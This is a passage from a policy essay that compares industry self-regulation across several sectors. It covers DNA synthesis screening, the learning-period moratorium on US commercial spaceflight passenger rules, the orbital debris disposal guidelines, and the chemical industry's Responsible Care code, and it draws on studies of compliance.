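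Which firms one counts also matters. The 700 include resellers and distributors, whereas IFP estimates that roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA. IGSC members would be at most about 18 percent of that smaller group. The "publicly identifiable" test can also miss companies that screen without advertising it and include companies that advertise their screening but do it badly.

The consortium's share of the industry has stayed at an estimated 80 percent, but five firms made up that share in 2009 and 36 do now. The consortium seems to have kept up with the market by recruiting, which means that several sizable new firms accepted the founders' norm. This is the best evidence that the norm has persisted, but it is not very strong, because the estimates come from the industry and compare capacity with market share.

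As far as anyone can tell, large firms comply and small ones mostly don't, as the cost-and-share argument would lead us to expect. But the consortium's rules may also contribute, because smaller firms can join but only those that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote. Berman adds that large firms have more reputation to protect.

Many small firms that don't screen may be unaware of the norm rather than opposed to it. Researchers interviewed by IBBIS in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the companies they bought from, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues argue that companies outside the early-adopting countries often don't screen because no policy has ever drawn their attention to it. Screening isn't set up by default, so a new DNA company has to find out that it exists, choose a system and hire someone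 to answer its alerts.

Joining the consortium does not guarantee good screening either, so the 80 percent figure reflects only promises to screen. In tests, both members and non-members have shipped orders they should have stopped, although the IGSC calls the best-known test misleading and maintains that its members screened correctly. Berman notes that the consortium has no formal way to hold members to account.

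### What partial coverage buys

Berman argues that one careless seller can undo everyone else's work if customers can shop around, so security depends on the least regulated country and the world needs a binding agreement. IFP replies that partial coverage can still do a lot of good, relying on a model developed in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist.

The model describes one person trying to buy dangerous DNA. The police or fear of the consequences may stop the person before they place an order. Otherwise, the person can succeed by finding a seller that doesn't screen, either deliberately or by chance, or by choosing a seller whose screening fails. A seller that catches the order may report it. The person tries again unless they are arrested or discouraged.

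IFP's paper does not give the probabilities behind the model, but a stripped-down version shows where the result comes from. Let k be the share of sellers that screen, e the chance that their screening works, and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good. A person who chooses sellers at random eventually succeeds with probability

(1 − ke) / (1 − ke(1 − r)).

Suppose that e is 90 percent and r is 50 percent (both invented figures).

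| Share of sellers that screen | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent lowers the chance of success by 5 points, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent lowers it by 12. IFP reports a similar pattern from the full model, in which patchy screening has almost no benefit and the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent.

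IFP therefore wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa repeated this target in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). Unlike the IGSC's 80 percent figure, the target is a share of companies, and the known share is below 10 percent. IFP also says that 80 percent is not a special threshold.

Whether the weakest-link objection holds depends heavily on r. If a refusal has no consequences, r is zero and the objection is correct, because the formula gives a 100 percent chance of success unless every seller screens perfectly. Screening by most of the industry helps only if a refused order often leads to an investigation or frightens the person off, so reporting and record-keeping matter as much as the screening software.

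The answer also holds only if outsiders can't tell which companies screen. In the simplified model, at 80 percent coverage, the person's chance of success rises from 44 to 72 percent if they have an even chance of identifying a non-screening seller at the start. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen.

This is a problem for a voluntary norm because customers can't reward a company for screening unless they know that it screens. IFP proposes a national mandate to solve this. If the law requires every seller to screen, a would-be attacker has to assume that any seller might, even if some break the law.

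IFP's comparison with car theft is less convincing. IFP says that theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. But a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a person seeking dangerous DNA may need to succeed only once. The example is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which DNA screening achieves little below 50 percent, if 2 percent was enough for cars.

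### From guidance to a condition of funding

The US government began with guidance, which the Department of Health and Human Services published in draft eight days after the IGSC's founding and in final form in October 2010. It recommended that sellers of double-stranded DNA check both customers and sequences. Some companies complained that it set a lower standard than the industry's own. Compliance was voluntary, but a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that it was widespread.

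According to the same report, federal grantees made up a very large share of American customers. If the government told them to buy from companies that screen orders, companies would have a strong incentive to do so. A federal advisory board had already recommended this in 2006.

In October 2023, the government revised its guidance to cover RNA, shorter sequences, makers of benchtop machines and customers. It did not make screening a condition of federal life sciences funding until its 2024 framework. Under that framework, grantees were to buy only from suppliers that declared their compliance, starting on 26 April 2025. No agency had yet produced a way to check those declarations.

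The condition had been in effect for nine days when an executive order of 5 May 2025 made its status uncertain. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government agency ASPR said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Specialists disagreed about whether it still applied in the meantime. Berman wrote that it remained in force, while Epstein and colleagues wrote that the order had rescinded it and that researchers were confused.

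The White House released the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026 and will phase it in until October 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone spending federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

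The policy relies much less on trust than the 2024 framework did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences that companies have long wanted, and test both suppliers and screening systems. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

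NIST may not be able to do all this. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, the agency's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the money will come in time. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, as this one rewrote its predecessor's.

### Buyers who carry the norm

Like the NIH Guidelines, NSTM-6 applies only to those who take federal money. Most of the recombinant DNA industry soon did not need grants, but Berman cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. A supplier that refused to screen would lose most of the American market to save about a pound an order, if the average costs above hold.

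The gap is still large. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that research without federal funding makes up about a quarter of all human pathogen research in the United States. A supplier whose customers include both federally and privately funded researchers may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but it is not required to. As NTI points out, a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to screen anyone.

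Buyers can also spread a norm across borders. IFP spoke to a German provider that had begun using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. No German law required this, and the American grant condition came from the short-lived framework of 2024. The provider tightened its practice in response to a rule that did not bind it and that nobody had yet enforced. Bankers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a similar effect on biotechnology firms there. The German case is a single anecdote from people who favour regulation, so it can't show how common such upgrades were.

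Some buyers have acted without a funding rule requiring them to. Scientists who design proteins with AI have adopted principles that commit them to buying from companies that screen. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to develop guidance on buying from such companies. These measures help most when the buyer is large or many buyers act together, because a single laboratory's business is worth little to a supplier.

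### The campaign for a law

In the United States, two bills would require screening of orders from private customers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), in January 2026. It would make every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers screen its orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of dangerous sequences.

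A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Policy Lenses*. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation to require screening across the whole market, since their competitors would then have to pay for it too. The preamble to NSTM-6 states that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

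Support for mandatory screening also comes from well outside the industry. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports on an open letter of 3 June from life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. The signatories include David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

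AI companies have a clear interest in such a law because their critics fear that chatbots will help unskilled people make biological weapons. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not substantially help them complete the full set, but those with access did better on 16 of the 17 tasks, and models have improved a great deal since. Screening adds a check between a chatbot's advice and the physical material. Another industry would have to comply and bear the cost, which doesn't make Altman's support insincere but does make a mandate easier to ask for.

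Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules in their own favour, among the risks of a mandate. The IGSC's members have both the expertise and the motive to do this. An earlier California bill shows how it might happen. It would have required companies to meet standards at least equivalent to those of IGSC members, so small companies would have had to follow a protocol written by a consortium in which they had no vote. The governor vetoed the bill for other reasons, including its cost and the prospect of a patchwork of state and federal rules.

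The best protection against capture is to have someone other than the established firms write the standard and test everyone against it. NSTM-6 gives both jobs to NIST, and under the Senate bill the Commerce Department would decide which sequences count as dangerous. Established firms could fail these tests too, so a mandate would not only benefit them. Free software and cheaper customer checks also make it less likely that a law would drive out small competitors. The protection depends on NIST's budget, though, because an agency without enough specialists of its own would have to borrow them from the companies it tests.

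Other governments are moving in the same direction, mostly slowly. According to Acelas and colleagues, no country explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers as of July 2026. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require sellers to verify a customer's identity and legitimate need, refuse suspicious orders and report them. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make non-compliance a criminal offence and let a regulator approve suppliers.

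Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024, and the government has named mandatory screening a priority. A cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites estimates that a British mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mainly by preventing pandemics. The costs are fairly easy to measure, but the benefits depend on how likely a man-made pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody knows either with much confidence.

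IFP estimates that the United States, China and the European Union are home to about 70 percent of gene-length providers. Mandates in all three would bring the share of providers covered close to IFP's target, if firms complied. China has the largest share, about a third of the world's providers. GenScript, an IGSC founder, is based there and screens its orders, and other leading Chinese companies have taken steps of their own. Without a Chinese mandate, American and European laws would cover only the 36 percent of gene-length providers based in those markets, plus any foreign firms that want to sell to American or European customers.

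### DNA made in the customer's laboratory

Screening by a DNA company works because the company sees each order before it makes the molecule. The maker of a benchtop synthesiser sells the machine once, and the buyer can then make DNA without placing further orders. Synthesis therefore moves from the firms that agreed on the norm to their customers' laboratories. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) now admits manufacturers of these machines, but checking who buys one is a much weaker safeguard than checking every sequence.

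For synthesisers, the 2024 framework covered only the sale. Under NSTM-6, a synthesiser that a laboratory buys with federal money must also refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has approved. Scientists who use such a machine will follow the screening norm by default, as computer users do with congestion control. But operating systems included congestion control before most of the public came online, whereas some synthesisers without these controls are already in use.

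In 王's account, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require it. Few machines are in use so far, and IFP argues that building in controls now would be far easier than retrofitting thousands of machines later. By IFP's count, nobody in the world was working on the problem full-time in June 2026.

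## Commercial spaceflight: passenger safety and orbital debris

The DNA synthesis firms wrote their protocol while governments were still deciding what to require of them. Companies that fly people into space have had more certainty, because Congress has barred the US regulator from setting most passenger safety standards since 2004. The ban is meant to let the few firms in the business gain experience and agree on their own standards. By contrast, space agencies published a rule about dead satellites in 2002, long before companies launched most of the satellites now in orbit, and outsiders can use tracking data to check whether operators follow it.

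### The learning period

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries, mainly to protect people on the ground and in aircraft. A 2004 law, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, also gave it authority over the safety of people on board, but suspended most of that authority for eight years. During this "learning period", or moratorium, the FAA can restrict a design feature or operating practice only after that feature or practice has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or has contributed to an event that could easily have done so.

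In the meantime, an informed-consent rule applies. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, a company must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and give the safety record of its own vehicle and of all others that have carried people. Passengers can ask questions, and the FAA checks before launch that the company has done all this. A few firmer rules require companies to train their crews, provide life support, and complete a test flight before they carry passengers, largely because a disabled crew could endanger people below.

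The law also removes much of the threat of lawsuits. Companies and passengers must waive claims against each other, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). A careless operator therefore has less to fear from regulators or injured customers than it would in most industries.

Congress has extended the moratorium repeatedly:

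| Congress acted in | New expiry date | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2012 | The original eight years |
| 2012 | 1 October 2015 | Too few flights to base rules on |
| 2015 | 1 October 2023 | Congress also told the FAA to help industry develop voluntary standards and to report on progress |
| 2023 and 2024 | 11 May 2024, later 1 January 2025 | Short extensions while industry and the FAA disagreed |
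| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Industry groups had asked for more time |

SpaceNews attributes the first extension of the moratorium to the lack of flights. By 2023 the FAA and the companies openly disagreed about whether it should end. The FAA told Congress in its *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities* that both it and the industry were ready for the moratorium to end. Major industry groups wanted it to continue until the industry was more mature and had made more progress on voluntary standards (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

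Every American company then flying people sat on COMSTAC, an FAA advisory committee, and all of them called the learning period crucial. A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze the technology at an early stage and argued that the FAA was already overwhelmed by its work on launches. Congress sided with the companies, so the learning period, which was supposed to last eight years, will have lasted 23.

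### The SpaceShipTwo accident

Only one accident has met the conditions for an exception. On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California. The co-pilot died and the pilot was seriously injured. The FAA could then have regulated the feature or practice responsible, but it issued no new rules on occupant safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend any.

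The board did send the FAA eight other recommendations. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) traces several changes to them, including new FAA inspection procedures and a task group on which safety events companies should report. The recommendations also led ASTM International, which writes technical standards, to set up a committee on commercial spaceflight. The accident thus encouraged voluntary standards. About thirteen months after the accident, Congress granted the longest extension of the moratorium so far.

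### What the standards work produced

ASTM's committee started in 2016 and published its first standard in 2019, on storing and handling liquid rocket propellants. Ligor and colleagues carried out their study for RAND because the 2015 law required an independent assessment. By December 2022 they had identified 20 relevant standards, though their breakdown by organisation adds up to 21:

| Organisation | Standards published | Subjects |
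|---|---|---|
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | 12 | Life support, air quality, launch sites, debris, re-entry risk |
| ASTM International | 6 | Propellant handling, terminology, classifying safety events, staff training, tolerance of failures |
| American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 2 | Moving mechanical parts, and a shared vocabulary for crewed spacecraft |
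| International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety | 1 | Safety certification |

Many of these standards have little to do with passengers, because Ligor and colleagues included anything that might affect the safety of commercial spaceflight. A standard for launch-site plans, for example, does little for the people on board. ISO had also published requirements for system safety in 2002, before the moratorium began.

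It is even harder to tell who follows the standards. RAND found that the companies had not adopted a common set and that each treated its own safety practices as proprietary. Some people told RAND that companies drew on published standards or on the FAA's non-binding 2014 recommendations, but RAND could not confirm this. COMSTAC itself described the industry's use of published standards as "minimal". The FAA reported that companies did not declare which standards they followed and that no third party checked. It is therefore unknown how many firms or flights the standards cover.

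Companies also did not want a shared system for reporting safety problems. They pointed out that the law protects airlines' reports from disclosure but did not protect theirs. They worried that a report could put off investors or give a competitor a lesson they had spent a great deal to learn.

RAND advised Congress to let the moratorium lapse in October 2023. It also recommended continuing work on voluntary standards, setting up a formal committee to gather the industry's views on regulation, and giving the FAA more resources. It did not recommend specific rules or a date for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, RAND did not find that the moratorium itself had helped standards develop. The FAA suspected that the lack of regulation had slowed their development, because engineers had no required level of performance to write standards for.

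### Too few flights, and too few firms

The companies' best argument is that nobody knows enough yet to standardise. By May 2025 there had been 51 licensed or permitted commercial flights with people on board, more than half of them since 2021. One of the 36 suborbital flights, the SpaceShipTwo test, ended in disaster, a failure rate of 2.8 percent. But with so few flights, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 14.5 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The other 15 flights went into orbit and none failed. Even if one orbital flight in ten ended in disaster, there would be about a one in five chance of 15 safe flights in a row.

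For comparison, NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated risk of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit from its flight record alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 800 flights without losing a crew. COMSTAC argued that the industry would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine, "which could take decades".

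The vehicles also have little in common. SpaceX and Blue Origin fly different types of capsule, while Virgin Galactic uses a winged vehicle. RAND researchers writing in SpaceNews accept that each vehicle would need standards specific to its design. A standard that suited all three might be too general to prevent many accidents.

However, NASA's threshold shows that standards are possible even when there have been few flights. Before companies may carry its crews, NASA requires them to estimate the risk from the spacecraft's design, rather than from 800 flights, and to meet its safety standards. Some of RAND's interviewees also thought that companies could start by agreeing on broad principles, and the researchers noted that engineers in other fields often develop safety standards alongside a new technology.

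NASA's requirements matter commercially because NASA is a large customer. By March 2023, SpaceX had flown eight orbital missions with people on board under FAA licences, six of them for NASA. A company that wants NASA's business has to meet its standards whatever the FAA does, much as a DNA supplier has to screen orders if it wants to sell to federally funded researchers. Suborbital tourists have no expert buyer acting for them, and the risk form they sign doesn't help them judge which company is more careful.

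The long moratorium has not tested whether self-regulation survives the arrival of new firms, because the expected new firms have not arrived. The FAA had expected Boeing to be certified by NASA in 2023, and Sierra Space was developing a crewed spaceplane, but in May 2025 the Congressional Research Service still counted only three companies that could launch people (Blue Origin, SpaceX and Virgin Galactic). Many more firms build components or plan space stations. Some of them are struggling to survive, and people RAND interviewed expected newer companies to find external standards harder to meet than established companies would.

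The safety norm that Congress hoped for is better described as never having formed than as having failed to persist. The three companies may well be careful, and by the cost-and-share argument they should be, since each would bear a large part of the damage from an accident. One person told RAND that "the entire industry would falter" if there were incidents. But that gives a company a reason to make its own vehicle safe, and much less reason to have its engineers write rules with competitors or to share what it has learned.

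The moratorium may also have weakened the incentive to finish the standards. In 2017 the FAA listed progress on voluntary standards among the signs that the industry was ready for a new safety framework, which might include regulation. Companies have since argued that regulation should wait because the standards are incomplete. A company that dislikes regulation therefore has little to gain by finishing the standards quickly. There is no evidence that any company stalled on purpose, and a shortage of engineers could explain the delay just as well. The FAA also gave companies a reason to finish the standards by suggesting that a successful industry scheme could reduce the need for government rules.

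Researchers also cannot tell how many standards there would have been without the moratorium. It covered every American operator, so they have no uncovered American operators for comparison, whereas for the chemical industry's safety code they could compare members with non-members.

### The position before the 2028 deadline

In April 2025, the FAA's industry committee on occupant safety reported no "urgent need for a new safety framework" because the industry was still at an early stage. The FAA had planned for the committee to have 20 to 30 members from current and prospective licence holders, training providers, industry groups and universities. The committee rejected the criticism that standards had come slowly, suggesting that their pace matched the industry's minimal growth and how much companies still had to learn. It also wanted better indicators of when the industry would be ready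 for a new framework. RAND had made a similar complaint about the existing indicators, which set no specific targets.

The moratorium still runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated on 17 November. Congress can extend it again or let it lapse. Two bills in the previous Congress proposed longer extensions than the one that passed, one until October 2031 and the other for five years from enactment.

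After the moratorium ends, the FAA would still need several years to write rules. In 2023 it expected the process to take about five years from the start of the industry committee, including 18 months for the committee's work. If the FAA has to begin drafting in January 2028, the remaining three and a half years would run to mid-2031. It would also have fewer ways to consult companies, because it closed COMSTAC in 2025 and the committee on occupant safety disbanded after reporting. A fatal accident could force the FAA to act sooner, with less preparation.

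### Why a dead satellite endangers everyone

Satellite operators face a different problem, because a badly managed satellite also endangers everyone else who uses the same orbits. A dead satellite can't steer to avoid a collision, and leftover fuel or a charged battery can make it explode. Collisions and explosions produce fragments that travel at several kilometres a second and can hit other objects. In 1978 Donald Kessler described how this could become a chain reaction that makes some orbits too dangerous to use, a scenario now called Kessler syndrome.

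The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris are larger than a centimetre, big enough to cause catastrophic damage. Tracking networks follow about 40,000 objects, of which some 11,000 are working satellites. Thin air at low altitudes slows debris until it falls and mostly burns up, but debris at higher altitudes can stay in orbit for centuries. ESA expects that even if launches stopped, collisions and explosions would add fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them.

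An operator can reduce the danger by using a satellite's last fuel to lower it, or by choosing a low orbit from the start. Saving fuel for disposal can mean ending a mission early, and much of the benefit goes to others over the following decades. As with congestion control, an operator with a small share of the traffic has little selfish reason to take these steps.

### The 25-year guideline

Governments set the norm for orbital debris. The space agencies of Europe, the United States, Japan and Russia founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993, and nine other agencies have joined since. In 2002 the committee published guidelines that became the basis for national laws and technical standards. Under these guidelines, a satellite or rocket stage in low Earth orbit, which extends up to 2,000 kilometres, should leave that region within 25 years of the end of its mission.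 The committee cannot penalise anyone, so compliance is up to each country and operator.

The entrants were mostly companies. ESA's latest environment report (2026) describes a marked shift since 2015 towards commercial operators, small satellites and large constellations. A constellation is a group of satellites that work as a single system, such as SpaceX's Starlink, which provides internet access. Operators launched more satellites in 2025 than in any earlier year.

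Compliance has risen with this growth, which could easily have destroyed the norm. ESA calculates that almost 90 percent of constellation satellites operate in orbits from which they would fall within 25 years even if their owners did nothing. Josses and Sanchez Ortiz (2026), in a presentation on ESA's debris work, note that the most popular orbits now meet the limit "by selection". An operator might choose a low orbit partly for other reasons, such as a faster connection, so compliance may take very little extra effort.

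ESA's charts distinguish commercial, civil, military and amateur satellites but print no percentages for them. Its 2025 overview found that adherence was improving especially in the commercial sector. The latest report does give figures by mass, for satellites that reached the end of their missions from 2020 onwards:

| Mass of satellite | Will leave within 25 years | Will leave within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
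| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | About 40% |

Constellations dominate the 100 to 1,000 kg group, and their owners often do more than the guideline asks. About half of the satellites in that group were already in orbits that met the 25-year limit, but their operators still took action to dispose of them. Constellation owners have a private reason to do this, because their dead satellites endanger their working ones. Google had a similar reason to fix BBR when its own connections were competing with each other.

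The record is worse for satellites that need help to come down. Each year over the last decade, operators successfully removed between 5 and 85 percent of the satellites whose orbits did not meet the 25-year limit, with a rising trend. For a five-year limit, the range was 5 to 65 percent. Operators also brought down more than 65 percent of rocket stages in a controlled way recently, up from about 10 percent a decade ago.

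These figures count satellites and rocket stages, not operators, so they don't show how many of the smaller operators comply. A few owners of large constellations can raise the average a great deal, and could lower it just as easily by moving to higher orbits or neglecting disposal. Josses and Sanchez Ortiz warn that a single large system can now change the risk in orbit.

The same compliance rate also provides less safety as traffic grows. If operators fail to remove 10 percent of the satellites they retire, they leave 10 in orbit when they retire 100 a year and 200 when they retire 2,000. ESA treats 90 percent as a common target for successful disposal but argues that the rate will soon have to approach 100 percent. Using its models, it estimates that on present trends the long-term risk in low orbit will be four times the level it regards as a first target for sustainability. The disposal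 norm has persisted through an enormous expansion of the industry, but it is still too weak for current traffic.

### From 25 years to five

Regulators have responded by tightening the rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies in the United States, adopted a five-year limit in 2022. According to *ESA*, a trade-press article from Advanced Television, the limit applies to networks with American licences and focuses on fleets in low orbit. Because a communications company can't operate without radio frequencies, the FCC has leverage that the space agencies' committee never had.

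ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own missions in 2023. It also required the chance of a retired satellite colliding with anything larger than a centimetre before it falls to stay below 1 in 1,000. ESA can impose these rules only on its own projects, but hopes others will follow. By April 2025, 19 countries and more than 150 organisations had signed a separate, voluntary debris charter that ESA helped to create.

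The move from a 25-year limit to a five-year limit tightened the norm in response to evidence. ESA's modelling shows that the 25-year limit slows the growth of debris but cannot reverse it. The five-year limit requires fairly little change from the largest group of entrants, since 88 percent of satellites between 100 and 1,000 kg already meet it. Operators of heavy satellites are much further from meeting it.

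### What tracking can and cannot show

Outsiders know all this because they can track satellites from the ground. ESA combines American and Russian tracking catalogues with its own database of spacecraft. It treats a satellite as retired once a full calendar year has passed without the satellite changing its orbit, then calculates how long it will take to fall. Solar activity changes atmospheric drag, so for many satellites ESA repeats the calculation with different starting years across the Sun's 11-year cycle and usually takes the median.

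ESA prefers this method to asking owners, some of whom would not reply. It makes compliance far easier to observe than passenger safety, where RAND had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. But ESA deliberately leaves out who owns each satellite, so its report puts pressure on the industry as a whole rather than on individual operators. A regulator or customer that wanted to penalise a careless operator would itself have to match the tracking data to an owner.

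Tracking also has gaps. It can't show when a satellite without an engine ends its mission, so ESA has to assume a typical lifetime. When one rocket releases dozens of satellites for different owners, identifying each one can take months.

The most important gap concerns explosions. Operators are supposed to drain the fuel and discharge the batteries of a retired satellite, but observers on the ground may mistake this for an ordinary manoeuvre or see nothing, so an operator can skip it without anyone noticing until the satellite breaks up. Propulsion faults caused about 43 percent of break-ups in the last ten years. Accidental and other non-deliberate break-ups have averaged 9.8 a year over the last two decades, compared with 9.3 over the whole space age. Because many more objects are now in orbit, the rate per object has probably fallen, but some of the objects breaking up now date from long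 before the current rules.

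## Chemical plants and nuclear power stations: codes with and without sanctions

This section covers the American chemical and nuclear industries because researchers have closely studied the effects of their safety codes. Both industries were well established before they adopted these codes, so neither is a case of a few founders setting a norm for a new technology. About 90% of chemical firms stayed outside their industry's code, so researchers could compare members with non-members. The chemical code had almost no sanctions. The nuclear code had several, but very few new companies entered that industry for decades. Together, the two cases help separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of new firms entering.

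### Responsible Care

Chemical companies lost the public's confidence in the 1980s, especially after the Bhopal disaster. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Unless they lived near a plant, people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it.

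The code has ten principles and originally listed more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, emergencies and worker safety. It specified the procedures firms should have, but not the results they should achieve. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

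King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's code worked without sanctions. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The industry association's members made up about a tenth of the firms but owned a third of the plants and produced most of the industry's output.

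Raw emissions would have been a poor measure, because plants differ in size and make different things. King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each narrow sector and year, they estimated how much a plant with s employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions E and that estimate:

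E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²),

where α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit the sector's plants that year. (They also standardised the gap to make sectors comparable.) A positive score means that a plant is dirtier than others of its size and kind.

In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up pollution cuts, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at their old pace.

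### Did bad firms join for the reputation?

King and Lenox explain the result partly by adverse selection. If the association admits anyone and checks nothing, firms with poor records join to look like clean ones. Membership then becomes a weaker sign of a good record, and clean firms have a reason to leave. The same can happen in a used-car market when buyers can't tell which cars are defective.

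The data partly fit this pattern. Members were dirtier than comparable non-members and more often worked in dirty sectors. They were also larger and better known, which is consistent with the cost-and-share argument. But King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms to join after 1990 and no sign of clean firms leaving. The association, founded in 1872, also imposed the code on its existing members, so many of the dirty firms can't have joined for the sake of Responsible Care. The data are stronger evidence that the code failed to keep poor performers out than that it attracted them. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

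Selection can also distort the comparison if firms that find pollution hard to reduce join to learn from others, because the code will then look useless even if it helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for pressures that would push a company into the association without affecting the plant they were studying. Suppose local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The code then costs Dow less to adopt, but a Dow plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. This approach assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner methods from one plant to the other.

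Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also had better data on plant size. King and Lenox had filled gaps in theirs with production ratios, which plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to similar non-members, about as much as the industry normally cuts in a year.

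*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and reached a more favourable conclusion, that membership made accidents less likely. The difference makes sense if firms follow advice that also saves them money. An explosion wrecks the firm's own equipment, and *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by the same pair, puts the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Emissions within the legal limits cost the firm that releases them much less. Even without sanctions, the code seems to have worked where members already had a private reason to comply.

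Membership may also have given firms' reputations some protection. After Bhopal, an accident at one firm did more damage to other firms' share prices than before, and Barnett and King found that this damage shrank again once Responsible Care began. That could mean plants had become safer, or only that investors believed they had.

### Adding outside auditors

The association gradually accepted that self-assessment was not enough. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

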